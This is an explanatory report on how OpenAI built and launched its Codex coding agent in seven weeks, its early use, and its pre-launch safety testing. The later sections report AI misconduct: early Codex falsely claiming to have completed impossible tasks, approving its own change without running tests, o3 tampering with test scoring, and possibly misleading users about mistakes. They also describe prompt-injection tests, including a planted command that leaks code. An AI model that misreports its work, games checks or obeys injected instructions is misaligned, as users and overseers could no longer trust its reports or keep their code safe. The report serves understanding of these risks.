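# Calvin French-Owen's account of the seven-week sprint to launch OpenAI Codex

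## What did French-Owen report about the building of Codex?

Codex is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks on its own, reading and editing files and running commands. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched it on 16 May 2025 as a "research preview", its label for a product released while still experimental. Two months later Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had helped build Codex and then left OpenAI, published an essay about his year at the company. He wrote that the team had gone from the first line of code to a public launch in seven weeks.

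The name "Codex" is confusing because OpenAI had already used it in 2021 for a code-completion model and in April 2025 for Codex CLI, a separate tool that runs in a terminal on the user's computer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, counted four OpenAI products with the name on launch day. The seven-week sprint French-Owen describes was only for the cloud agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

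Before joining OpenAI in May 2024, French-Owen co-founded Segment, a customer-data company that Twilio bought in 2020 for $3.2 billion. He left OpenAI in June 2025, wanting to found a company again. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*, quotes him as writing that there "wasn't any personal drama" in the decision, and Shibu (2025), in *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, adds that he was "craving a fresh start".

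The essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, appeared on his personal website on 15 July 2025. He said he wrote it because there was a lot of noise about OpenAI but few first-hand accounts of working there. Most of it therefore describes the company's culture: its growth from about 1,000 to over 3,000 people in his year there, its secrecy, its reliance on Slack for messaging, and (more briefly) its attitude to safety. Willison (2025), in a short notice posted the same day under the same title, called the essay "absolutely crammed with detail" about OpenAI's culture that he had not seen elsewhere.

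This account is still one man's recollection. Several news outlets retold the story within days, but they all quoted the same text, so their agreement is not further evidence for it. TechCrunch's report, *A former OpenAI engineer describes what it's really like to work there*, says that French-Owen could not immediately be reached for comment.

### How a Codex task runs

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the launch announcement, shows one completed task, a change titled "Fix /diff error with special characters". A diff is a line-by-line listing of changes to a set of files. The title and the accompanying test suggest that a command for showing diffs mishandled file names with unusual characters.

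To have such a bug fixed, a user opens Codex in the ChatGPT sidebar, chooses the project's repository (its code, stored on the hosting site GitHub), describes the problem in ordinary words and clicks "Code". OpenAI's servers then create a container, an isolated computing environment for this one task, and load a copy of the repository into it. A setup script installs any other software the project needs. The container has internet access during this setup. That access ends before the model starts work, according to OpenAI's (2025) Codex addendum to an existing system card, a report on a model's safety tests.

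Codex launched with codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 trained further in software engineering. It looks through the files for the code behind the faulty command, edits that code and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, it can edit the code and run the tests again. Developers can leave it a text file called AGENTS.md with advice on the project, and codex-1's standing instructions require it to run every check the file lists. In the pictured example, the work ended when a test of file names in quotation marks passed.

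Codex then commits the change, which records it in the container's copy of the project but leaves the real project unchanged. It also returns a summary that cites the terminal logs and test results. The user reads the diff and can ask for revisions, copy the code to a local machine, or open a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that a person can review before merging. OpenAI told users that they still had to check all of the agent's code by hand before using it. OpenAI estimated that a task took between 1 and 30 minutes, and Willison put the usual wait at 8 to 10 minutes.

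At launch, users could not correct the agent halfway through a task, a limitation that nonetheless fitted what the team was trying to make. On the Y Combinator Startup Podcast's *We're All Addicted To Claude Code* (2026), French-Owen recalled that two rivals were already out, the AI code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, which works in the terminal. His team expected programming to feel more like working with a coworker who takes a request, goes away and comes back with a pull request. In 2026 he still thought this was roughly the right direction, though he conceded that most programmers had gone to terminal tools instead.

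### The seven weeks

OpenAI employees were duplicating one another's work before the company decided to push for a Codex launch. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes French-Owen's recollection of "~3-4 different Codex prototypes floating around" at the time. Small groups had started such projects on their own initiative. Thibault Sottiaux, later the engineering lead for Codex, was probably among these people. He told Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter, that he had been working on "a few prototypes that were pre-Codex".

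French-Owen came back early from parental leave to join the effort. About a week later two teams merged, somewhat chaotically, and the sprint began. Counting back seven weeks from the 16 May launch puts the first line of code at about 28 March 2025.

French-Owen lists a core team of about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market (sales and marketing) staff and one product manager. Seventeen people working for seven weeks comes to 119 person-weeks, or a little over two years of one person's time. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that all 17 worked on the project for the full seven weeks, and it leaves out everyone who helped from elsewhere in the company, including the people who trained o3.

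The total of 119 person-weeks also doesn't account for long hours. Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost* reproduces French-Owen's description of his own routine. Most nights he was up until 11 or midnight, his newborn child woke him at 5:30, and he left for the office again at 7. He also worked most weekends. He called it "probably the hardest I've worked in nearly a decade", much of which he had spent running a startup. He doesn't give hours for the rest of the team, but says they all pushed hard. If everyone had worked 70 hours a week, the 119 person-weeks would equal about 208 weeks of 40 hours. Long hours may therefore explain a good part of the speed.

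According to French-Owen, the team had seven weeks to build the software that runs the containers and a faster way of loading large repositories into them. The agent had to handle the many operations of git, the program developers use to record and combine changes to code, and users needed a new interface inside ChatGPT. He also lists internet access for the agent, although users could not turn it on until 3 June, eighteen days after the launch.

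French-Owen said on the Y Combinator Startup Podcast that the researchers made the Codex model by taking a checkpoint (a saved state of a model) from what he thought was o3 and training it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempted coding problems, such as repairing failing tests or adding a feature, and the training strengthened whatever behaviour led to good results. According to OpenAI, the tasks came from real-world coding, and the training aimed at code in the style human reviewers prefer.

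As the launch date approached, the team needed more engineers experienced with ChatGPT's code. It asked ChatGPT's managers, and two engineers were ready to start the next day.

French-Owen and four colleagues stayed until 4 a.m. the night before the launch, deploying the new code to the servers that users reach. Much of OpenAI's product ran on a monolith, a single large program that holds many services, which French-Owen called "a bit of a dumping ground." Releasing a new version took hours. The team returned to the office for the announcement and livestream at 8 a.m., when they switched the features on and watched the traffic arrive.

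French-Owen wrote that he had never seen an organisation of any size go from an idea to a "fully launched + freely available product" so quickly. However, the 16 May release was a research preview, without image inputs or any way to steer the agent mid-task. It was free only in that existing customers paid nothing extra for the first weeks. Access began with the Pro ($200 a month), Business and Enterprise plans, and was extended to the $20 Plus plan on 3 June.

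### Why he thought it went so fast

French-Owen's explanation is mostly about how OpenAI makes decisions. When he arrived, he asked about the roadmap for the next quarter and was told there wasn't one. Ideas came from individual researchers and engineers, who had, in his words, "a strong bias to action". They usually started without asking permission, and a team would form around whatever looked promising. No central committee made software design decisions, and the team that was going to do the work generally decided for itself. Once the company chose a direction it went "all in", but it could also change direction abruptly. He compared OpenAI to Facebook in its early years, which is perhaps natural because many of OpenAI's engineers had come from there.

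The two borrowed ChatGPT engineers are his best concrete example. The request for them took a day, whereas at many companies of 3,000 people it would wait for the next round of planning or turn into an argument about headcount.

He also credits the Codex team. Its members were senior and needed coordination but little direction, and he thought the project would have failed without them.

French-Owen's explanation is plausible, and he was well placed to see what happened. But he is an insider explaining a success, and most of the habits he describes were common across the company, including on projects that took far longer than seven weeks, so they can't by themselves explain why Codex was built so quickly. The habits also had drawbacks. The freedom to start a Codex prototype without permission led to three or four of them, and he had come across "half a dozen libraries" that did much the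 same job in OpenAI's code. The dumping ground that kept five people up until 4 a.m. was arguably another result of these habits.

French-Owen's account also suggests competition as a reason, though he doesn't make much of it. He wrote that "every week counted" during the sprint, which makes sense given that programmers were already using Cursor and Claude Code. Competition explains the team's long hours better than it explains how they got the work done.

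### Early use

French-Owen wrote that he had never seen a product get as much immediate use as Codex did "just from appearing in a left-hand sidebar". He attributed this to the power of ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. Only a small share of them had a plan that included Codex on the first day.

His main figure for Codex after launch is 630,000 public pull requests in 53 days. That period ran from 16 May to about 8 July, a week before the essay came out, and the average was about 11,900 a day. Shibu misreports the figure as the number of engineers Codex reached, which is a much larger claim because one engineer can open dozens of pull requests.

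The figure shows an impressive amount of activity, but it is an incomplete measure of useful work. It covers only public repositories, and most commercial code is private, so the full total must have been higher, though French-Owen did not say by how much. It also omits every task in which the user copied the code to a local machine or just got an answer to a question.

A pull request, though, is only a proposal. PRarena, a public tracker run by Albert Avetisian, searches GitHub every three hours for pull requests by coding agents and records how many the projects' maintainers merge. In the chart that Willison reproduced, the rate for Codex fell from about 80 per cent in late May 2025 to about 60 per cent at the start of October. Even at the higher rate, about 126,000 of the 630,000 pull requests would not have been merged. The rate probably overstates the agent's success somewhat, because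 users could discard results they disliked before a pull request was opened. Neither the total nor the merge rate distinguishes new features from corrected typing errors.

Between May and August 2026, Codex produced about 23,100 public pull requests per weekday, roughly double the average of those first 53 days, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents' pull requests. Claude Code produced about 71,000 per weekday. By July 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer OpenAI product, had 10 million users between them, according to Latent Space's *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026).

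## Did Codex really take only seven weeks?

French-Owen's figure of seven weeks is probably about right for the time from the first line of the product's code to its launch. But OpenAI took far longer than that to develop a coding agent. When the sprint began, the company already had o3, the model behind codex-1, and its staff had been using home-made coding tools for months.

French-Owen acknowledged the work that came before the sprint. He wrote that OpenAI set a goal in November 2024 of launching a coding agent in 2025, and that by February 2025 a few internal tools were using its models "to great effect". In a footnote, he credited other teams at the company, including those for reinforcement learning, human data and infrastructure, who "made this all possible".

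### The months before the sprint

*How Codex is built* (Gergely, 2026) dates the start of the work to 2024, when OpenAI was trying several approaches to a software agent. That autumn, the company made an "Autonomous Software Engineer" one of its main goals for the next year because its president, Greg Brockman, and chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted one. In Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, Brockman describes the same goal but dates it to the start of 2025. This complicates French-Owen's account of a company where ideas come from below. Individuals may well have started the prototypes on their own, but the company's leaders set the goal that those prototypes ended up serving, and it had a deadline.

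Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, described the early experiments on launch day in *ChatGPT Codex*, a Latent Space podcast interview. People at OpenAI were giving reasoning models access to a terminal so they could run commands. A designer showed him one such tool, Scientist, while it was changing its own code. Embiricos was "mind blown", though he admitted that the change, something like a new background colour, would impress nobody now.

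He joined one of the teams working on this. People wanted to run the agent on their own computers, where a mistaken command could damage their files, so the team had to make it safe as well as useful. Much of what they learned went into Codex CLI, which they also connected to OpenAI's automated testing system so it could fix failing tests by itself. The team then wanted a bigger model that could think for longer without stopping for approval, and decided the agent should have its own computer. The cloud version of Codex grew out of this work.

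In Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI's Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*, Sottiaux, the engineering lead, recalled two internal projects. One was a terminal tool that used o3 but was not really an agent. It gathered code that seemed relevant, put it all into the prompt and had the model attempt the problem in one go. About 50 people used it immediately after its release. The other was a true agent that found its own context and worked in a virtual sandbox. It had hundreds of users in early 2025.

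That agent was already quite close to what OpenAI launched in May. Sottiaux said OpenAI then combined the two approaches under one team, which is probably the "slightly chaotic" merger French-Owen described. The accounts don't fully agree, because Gergely describes separate teams for the cloud product and the CLI. It is also unclear from them whether the merged team reused code from the prototypes. If it did, the "first lines of code" were the first lines of a new version.

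### Model, prototypes and product

It helps to keep three clocks apart: one for the model, one for the prototypes and one for the product that OpenAI launched.

The time spent on the model is the hardest to determine. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so some form of it existed at least five months before Codex came out. Turning it into codex-1 took further training. Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* that OpenAI's reasoning models were better at programming contests than almost everyone at the company, yet weren't that good at producing code a professional would merge. The further training was meant to teach the model to do that, and Embiricos compared it to a brilliant graduate's first three years in a job. The model learned to match the style of existing code, test its changes and write a short, useful description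 of a pull request.

Nobody involved seems to have said when that training began. French-Owen lists the custom model among the sprint's achievements, which suggests that much of the training took place within the seven weeks. Josh Ma, an engineer on the project, gave some support for this in the Latent Space interview. Soon after he arrived, he wanted to correct the model's bad habits by adding instructions to its prompt, but the researchers told him they would train the habits out instead. He still argued for small fixes to use until the next training run finished, so training evidently continued while the engineers built the product. But the model also needed realistic coding environments to practise in, and Sequoia Capital reports that creating these was as hard as developing the model. Some of that preparation could easily have started before the sprint.

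Including the prototype work, Codex took at least six months if measured from the company's goal in November 2024, and longer if measured from the first experiments.

Only the work on the product took seven weeks, and Ma's account makes that figure believable. He led the work on the platform that runs Codex's containers, and on launch day he said he had been at OpenAI for two months. In his job interview, he and Embiricos were still debating whether the agent should run in the terminal or somewhere else. So the form of the product was unsettled not long before the first code, which French-Owen's count puts at about 28 March. Ma said this two months before French-Owen's essay appeared, so he can't have fitted his dates to it.

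According to Sequoia Capital, OpenAI used identical containerised environments to train the agent and to run it for customers. Much of the container software that French-Owen lists as part of the seven-week sprint therefore probably already existed for training.

### What the team put off

OpenAI met its launch date partly by leaving things out. When Embiricos explained to Sequoia Capital why Codex and Codex CLI were still separate products, he said one of his favourite things about the company was "how willing we are to cut scope and just launch things quickly". The team meant to bring the two products closer together later.

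The team also postponed image input, mid-task correction and access through ChatGPT's mobile app, although Codex worked on the mobile website. Ma wanted Codex to write a project's AGENTS.md file automatically, using the owner's pull requests and feedback, but "we figured we'd ship faster rather than later". The team had not decided how much users should be able to customise the container, for example by supplying their own ready-made environment. It also held back internet access for safety reasons, although French-Owen counts that access as part of what the sprint produced.

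Just before the launch, some of the team looked back at their original plan and saw how much they had added to it. One addition was an interactive console for setting up the agent's environment, which Ma decided they needed. Embiricos said they had chosen a fully independent agent because they thought it "would be the smallest scope thing to ship", but that it "probably isn't".

Launching inside ChatGPT probably saved considerable time, because ChatGPT already had the accounts, payments, interface and way of finding users that a standalone product would have needed. French-Owen wrote that the team departed from ChatGPT's chat-based code in places but reused a lot of earlier work. One of the Latent Space hosts noticed an example on his phone, a Codex notification that read "starting research". The team had borrowed it from deep research, another ChatGPT feature.

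The saving had a drawback, because ChatGPT's code was difficult to work in. Embiricos described an engineer who built a new system quickly with AI tools and then had to move it into ChatGPT's main codebase, where the rate of progress "just, like, plummets". The late-night deployment before the Codex launch fits that description.

Calling Codex a research preview also let the team launch with questions still open. It had not settled a price, and Embiricos said the interface was definitely not in its final form. In an alpha test before the launch, many people had not found Codex very useful. The team compared them with colleagues at OpenAI and decided that the difference was mindset, and that Codex worked best for people who tried many tasks at once without worrying much about each. The team changed the introduction for new users to encourage this. Before selling Codex as a finished product,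 OpenAI would probably have wanted stronger evidence that customers would work this way.

### How far to trust the essay

French-Owen wrote three weeks after leaving OpenAI and two months after the launch, so his memory was fresh. But he called the launch one of the highlights of his career, and a short timetable makes both him and OpenAI look good.

Some readers on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, thought the essay too positive to be honest, and one called it a "puff piece". Others pointed out that praising a former employer is good for a career, and that a founder might want to stay on good terms with Altman, who has great influence over funding in Silicon Valley. French-Owen was already rich from the sale of Segment, but one commenter doubted that this meant incentives no longer affected him.

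Commenters also pointed to money, recalling that OpenAI had once been able to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it. A commenter who works at OpenAI replied that the company had never used this power and had since given it up, but accepted that people tend to speak well of companies they own shares in. Another said OpenAI might still be able to exclude former staff from tender offers, the organised sales in which they can turn private shares into cash. French-Owen doesn't say in the essay whether he held any shares.

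A commenter who had apparently worked with French-Owen at Segment defended him, saying he had "just worked like this" there too, choosing his own projects and throwing himself into them. This is decent evidence that he was sincere about the long nights and the excitement, but he could still have misremembered the timetable.

French-Owen criticised duplicated code, tests that often broke and OpenAI's failure to publish most of its safety work, so the complaint that he had nothing bad to report is wrong. He also mentioned the November goal, the earlier tools and the rival prototypes, all of which make the seven weeks less astonishing. Someone trying to inflate the achievement would probably have left them out.

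His numbers are approximate, though. The roles he lists add up to about 17 people, but at the end of the essay he thanks 19 colleagues on the "Codex core team", or 20 people including him. "7 weeks" could be approximate too, but an error of a week either way would hardly matter. The bigger risk is that readers mistake the figure for the whole development time.

### Later projects and the current pace

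OpenAI has since reported an even shorter project. In *How we used Codex to build Sora for Android in 28 days*, Hum and Marsan (2025) describe how four engineers built the Android version of Sora, an app that generated videos from written prompts. The team had an internal build after 18 days and launched the app publicly 10 days later, in November 2025. The project took 16 engineer-weeks, compared with 56 for the eight engineers on the original Codex sprint. Hum and Marsan estimate that Codex wrote 85 per cent of the Android app's code.

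The count for Sora's Android app also began after some of the work had been done. Sora already existed on the iPhone, and the Android team had a small prototype. Codex could read the iPhone code and translate its logic into the language used on Android. When the engineers asked Codex for the whole app in one prompt, the result worked but was poor and unreliable, so they designed the architecture and wrote some representative features themselves. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, which left less than six months to see how well the app's code would last.

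*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a project that did begin with an empty repository. In late August 2025 three engineers, later seven, set out to build an internal product without writing any code by hand. Five months later Codex had produced about a million lines, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

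That estimate is hard to check because there was no hand-coded version for comparison. Lopopolo also gives 1,500 merged pull requests at an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, which comes to roughly 430 engineer-days. That is 61 engineer-weeks if the average includes weekends and 86 if it doesn't, somewhat more than the engineers' share of the Codex sprint. The two products are too different for this to prove much, but it suggests that the seven-week sprint was fast even by the standards of teams with much better tools.

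The Codex team used AI agents on its own product from early on. The product's code name was WHAM, partly because those letters never appeared as a separate word in OpenAI's code, so an agent told to work "in WHAM" could find the right files with a simple search. At 1 a.m. on launch day, after hours stuck on a broken animation, an engineer gave the problem to Codex four times, and one of the attempts fixed it.

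By February 2026 this had become the normal way of working. The team told Gergely that Codex had written more than 90 per cent of the code for the new Codex desktop app, and that a typical engineer ran four to eight agents in parallel. Andrew Ambrosino, who worked on the app, said in Every's *Transcript* that he had tried to start using the app to build itself as soon as possible, and that he now used it for 99 per cent of the code he wrote.

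The team was releasing new versions of Codex internally up to three or four times a day, and to the public every few days. These were updates to an existing product, so they don't show how quickly OpenAI could now build another Codex. Writing code had stopped being the main limit on speed. Hum and Marsan found that they spent their time making decisions, giving feedback and integrating changes, while Lopopolo's team ran short of people to test what the agents had made. The Codex team trained a separate model to review code, and Sottiaux told Gergely that about nine in ten of its comments pointed to real problems, a rate he considered at least as good as human reviewers'.

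## What safety testing did Codex get before launch?

OpenAI named four dangers specific to a coding agent and published mostly good test results for three of them. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, it relied mainly on tests it had already run on o3. OpenAI also kept the agent offline while it worked, which compensated for much of what the tests left uncertain.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), an eight-page document dated the day of the launch. In *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI could easily have skipped the document by arguing that Codex was a preview and codex-1 was not a fully new model. He credited the company for publishing it anyway.

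OpenAI first reran two of its standard tests for chat models on codex-1. Across 13 kinds of forbidden content, codex-1 matched o3 in seven and did slightly worse in six. Its lowest score was 0.96, meaning 96 per cent of its answers were not unsafe. On StrongReject, a public set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), it scored 0.98 against o3's 0.97. So the extra training in software engineering had done little harm to the safety behaviour codex-1 inherited from o3.

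### Harmful tasks

The most obvious way to misuse a coding agent is to have it write malicious software. OpenAI's models already refused some harmful coding jobs, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs, because their general training covered drug dealing. Malware is harder to police because legitimate programmers sometimes use the same techniques, such as when working on the kernel, the core of an operating system.

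OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy on malware and trained codex-1 on artificial examples made up of requests, code snippets and configured environments. The model learned to refuse some requests and to answer others only with background or defensive information.

OpenAI then tested codex-1 on two sets of requests. The model refused 97 per cent of a large set of artificial requests, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and 98 per cent of a "golden set" of cases chosen by the company's policy experts. The golden set is probably the better evidence, because the artificial requests may have looked a lot like the training examples.

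Neither score measures how often codex-1 refused honest programmers' requests, and a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 1.0. OpenAI had tested o3 for unnecessary refusals, and it complied with 84 per cent of the harmless requests in the company's standard chat test. OpenAI gave no such figure for codex-1, although it said it wanted to avoid excessive refusals.

Two automated monitors backed up the refusals. One looked for attempts to produce malware and the other for tasks that broke OpenAI's rules in other ways. OpenAI didn't report how accurate they were. Codex had no internet connection, so it could not carry out an attack itself, such as flooding a website with traffic. But it could still write malicious code for a user to run elsewhere, and only the refusals and the monitors helped prevent that.

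### Coding mistakes

OpenAI listed buggy and insecure code as a risk, but the addendum includes no test of how often codex-1 produced it. The launch announcement gives coding benchmarks. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, measures whether a model can fix real bugs from public projects, but a working fix can still be insecure.

The safeguards were meant to limit the damage Codex could do. It could reach only the files in its container, so it could not wipe a folder on the user's computer, and without a network connection it could not accidentally delete a remote database. Josh Ma told Latent Space on launch day that tasks also stopped after an hour. During development, he had seen the model go "off the rails" and run for two hours.

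Users had to find bugs in the code itself, using the logs and test results that Codex cited as a guide. Within minutes of getting access, one of the Latent Space hosts found that Codex could not work out how to run his project's tests, so it checked only that the file's syntax was valid and then approved its own change. He thought this happened because he had not yet written an AGENTS.md file. The log would have shown that the tests had never run, but a user in a hurry could easily miss that.

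### False claims of completion

In early testing, Codex often claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks. For example, when asked to modify code that didn't exist, it might report that it had. Mowshowitz thought a model would learn this habit only if its training rewarded it. That is plausible, because an undetected false report gets the same reward as a real success.

To address this, OpenAI trained codex-1 on tasks that had something wrong with them. It made real coding environments harder and generated artificial ones. Some lacked files needed for the task, and in others the request assumed a different repository from the one in the container. The model lost reward when its results did not match what it had done. It gained reward for correctly pointing out a missing file, a limit of the environment or something it was unsure about, so over many attempts admitting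 failure became the better strategy.

After this training, the share of test cases in which codex-1 correctly reported that it couldn't complete the task rose from 15 to 85 per cent. OpenAI had found the fault early enough to build a new training method and use it before the launch.

Even so, codex-1 failed to report 15% of these impossible tasks correctly. Mowshowitz remarked that "85% really isn't 99%" and wanted OpenAI to find every point in training where a model could get away with pretending, though he admitted this was asking a lot. The improvement may also have been smaller on real work, because the test cases were artificial and similar to the training tasks. But most of what users ask for is possible, so presumably well under 15% of all tasks ended in a false claim.

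OpenAI was less careful in the launch announcement. It told users that when Codex is uncertain or tests fail, it "explicitly communicates these issues", but figures OpenAI published the same day showed that Codex did not always do so.

The test also doesn't cover the opposite fault, giving up on a task that could be done. Sequoia Capital reports that the models occasionally abandoned complex tasks with messages like "sorry, I don't have enough time to do this".

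### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI system reads, meant to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Coding agents are exposed because they read a lot of text written by other people, including the documentation of any software a project depends on. OpenAI worried that an attacker could get Codex to leak private code, destroy data or insert a backdoor (a hidden way into the user's program).

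OpenAI trained codex-1 to ignore such text using the instruction hierarchy, a method that teaches a model to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. It then planted attacks in coding tasks. Some were meant to make the model abandon its work, and others to make it do something at a later step, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. codex-1 ignored 98 per cent of the attacks.

In testing, 2 in 100 injections still succeeded, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance, 35 attempts would give a better than even chance of success. An attacker who found a wording that worked could also reuse it on other people's projects. The two attacks OpenAI describes are fairly harmless, and the company does not say how codex-1 did against attempts to add a backdoor, though Ma said it had resisted certain attempts at exfiltration (smuggling data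 out) in the safety tests.

The container was therefore an important second defence. Without an internet connection, Codex could not come across a malicious web page during a task, and if it followed a malicious instruction hidden in the repository, it could not send the code anywhere. The container did not prevent Codex from adding a backdoor, so the user would have to notice it among the proposed changes.

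### Cutting off the internet

OpenAI lists the lack of internet access as a safeguard against three of its four risks, all except false claims. Ma said the team withheld access because, although the safety tests had gone well, they "still don't fully understand" what an agent acting freely in its own environment would do, and many risks of this kind remained. He hoped to allow access to certain sites later.

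Blocking the connection was sensible because it works just as well whether the model is confused, fooled by an attacker or obeying a malicious user, so the team didn't have to predict which would happen. But it made Codex less useful. Mowshowitz mentioned reports that the agent struggled when it needed to install more software during a task, which he considered a major problem.

On 3 June OpenAI gave Codex optional internet access. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quotes Sam Altman warning of "complex tradeoffs" and telling people to read about the risks first. Access is off by default, and users turn it on separately for each environment. They can allow every site, only the sites they name, or a preset list of sites that programmers commonly download software from. They can also block the types of request normally used to send data.

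OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the option, gives an example of what can go wrong. A user asks Codex to fix a problem described on a GitHub page. The description includes a command, presented as a way to reproduce the bug, that sends the project's latest change to a stranger's server. Codex runs the command and leaks the code. At launch, the command would have failed because the container had no internet connection.

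Willison thought the design looked sensible, but he pointed out that any of the 71 domains on the ready-made list might offer a way to get data out. Users who didn't change the setting kept the protection Codex had launched with. For those who allowed every site, a successful injection could now send their code anywhere, and attackers could plant instructions on any website.

### Severe risks

OpenAI tests its models for severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, which at the time tracked three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs additional safeguards. The addendum covers this in three short paragraphs and contains no new results from these tests.

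OpenAI instead relied on codex-1's similarity to o3, which it had already tested and found below High in every category. The extra training for codex-1 had mainly concerned safety and coding style, and the model performed about as well as o3 on benchmarks such as SWE-bench. OpenAI concluded that the model's capabilities in the dangerous areas had not changed much. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges these questions, determined that codex-1 was also below High in all three categories.

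The tests codex-1 inherited from o3 were extensive. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, released with o3 in April 2025, reports that o3 solved 59 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each. It could not break into either of two simulated networks unless the testers supplied part of the solution. Several biology tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

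Outside organisations had also examined o3, including the US and British government AI institutes and the security firm Pattern Labs. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities, found o3 tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of one programming test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, considered catastrophic harm unlikely but warned that o3 might mislead a user about a mistake, leaving faulty code in place. This behaviour resembles the problem OpenAI found in early versions of Codex.

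The argument from similarity is quite convincing for biology because, although the margin was thin, training a model to write tidy pull requests is unlikely to teach it virology. The argument is weaker for hacking and self-improvement, which both depend on programming skill and which SWE-bench measures only indirectly. One early user quoted by Mowshowitz complained that codex-1's benchmarks were roughly unchanged from o3's, which supports OpenAI's reasoning. Mowshowitz would have liked more detail on the severe risks but was broadly satisfied.

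### What the addendum leaves out

OpenAI doesn't give dates for the tests or say how many people or hours they involved, so there is no way to tell how much of the seven weeks went into safety. The closest it comes to a date is saying that the false claims turned up in "early testing".

It also leaves out how many cases each test contained, which matters for scores this close to perfect. If codex-1 failed 2 injections out of 100, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. With 20 failures out of 1,000, it would probably be between 1 and 3 per cent. Some of OpenAI's tests were small. According to a note in the o3 system card, one category of forbidden content had only 30 prompts.

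The addendum names no outside evaluator of codex-1. People outside OpenAI used Codex before the launch, but they mostly reported on whether it was useful. Cisco, the software firms Temporal and Superhuman, and Kodiak, which develops self-driving technology, tried it on their own code. A Latent Space host on a "trusted testers" team discovered that he had been using Codex wrongly by sitting and watching it work. The media company Every had been testing it "for a few days", according to Every's *OpenAI Launches Codex* (2025). The lessons of the alpha test were also about usability. Any of these people might have noticed a safety problem, but OpenAI doesn't describe them as looking for one.

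The addendum also doesn't report any attempt to break into the software around the model, as opposed to fooling the model itself. In December 2025, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust reported a critical flaw in Codex that could have exposed users' GitHub credentials, and OpenAI had fixed it by February 2026, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*. No source ties the flaw to the seven-week sprint. OpenAI had been changing Codex for seven months when the flaw was reported, so the faulty code may not have been in the launch version.

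## Does building this fast leave too little time for safety review?

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #125*, French-Owen wrote that safety at OpenAI was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Mowshowitz or LessWrong, a forum where many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. He saw many people building safety systems, mainly for practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection. Fewer worked on what he called theoretical risks, such as an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, or AI systems seeking power. He also thought OpenAI should publish much more of its safety work.

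French-Owen doesn't say how long the review of Codex took. None of the core team jobs he lists was in safety, so people elsewhere in the company presumably did much of the testing.

Mowshowitz was pleased to hear that so much safety work was going on, but he couldn't judge work he hadn't seen, and he thought that keeping it private might make it less useful. He also said that "their safety focus is not my safety focus", which French-Owen had more or less conceded. Some current and former OpenAI staff disputed that there was a large body of unpublished research on the gravest risks. One said that there wasn't much research of this kind and that most of it was already public. Another said that OpenAI had sometimes discouraged publishing it.

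The harshest criticism from a former insider came before the Codex sprint. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, the month French-Owen joined, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### How a short schedule squeezes review

To influence the release, reviewers have only the time between the model's completion and its launch to test the finished version and report what they find.

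In a hypothetical seven-week project (these are not figures for Codex), if the model is final at the end of week five, reviewers have 14 days. If a full round of tests takes five days and retraining the model to correct a fault takes four, then one round of tests, one correction and a second round to check it would use all 14 days. If the second round reveals another fault, the team has to launch with it or postpone.

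If the model is four days late and the launch date doesn't move, the reviewers lose 29 per cent of their time and have one day left for the second round, although the delay is only 8 per cent of the 49-day project. A 26-week project with the same proportions would give them 52 days, enough to correct the model and test it again five times.

The argument depends on the launch date being hard to move. OpenAI's goal was to release a coding agent in 2025, so in principle Codex could have waited months. But French-Owen's remark that "every week counted" suggests a delay would have been unpopular, and it is harder to ask for one when a livestream is only days away.

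Fatigue makes this worse, because people who have worked most nights and weekends for seven weeks are more likely to miss a fault or persuade themselves it can wait. For Codex, fatigue was probably a bigger danger in the software the tired engineers were building around the model than in the model's safety tests, though French-Owen doesn't say what hours the safety staff worked.

### Testing during development

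Safety reviewers can start before the model is finished. More than 100 outside testers spent several months trying to make GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, misbehave before OpenAI launched it in 2024, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They tested snapshots from different stages of training.

OpenAI seems to have done some of this with Codex. In early testing, it caught Codex falsely claiming to have completed tasks. In the hypothetical project, a fault found in week three would not use up any of the reviewers' 14 days.

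However, each new round of training can change how a model behaves, so a good result on an early snapshot may not hold for the version that customers get. Someone still has to repeat the important tests at the end to catch faults that the last training run introduces. Early testing helps most with faults that are already visible halfway through.

### Relying on the review of o3

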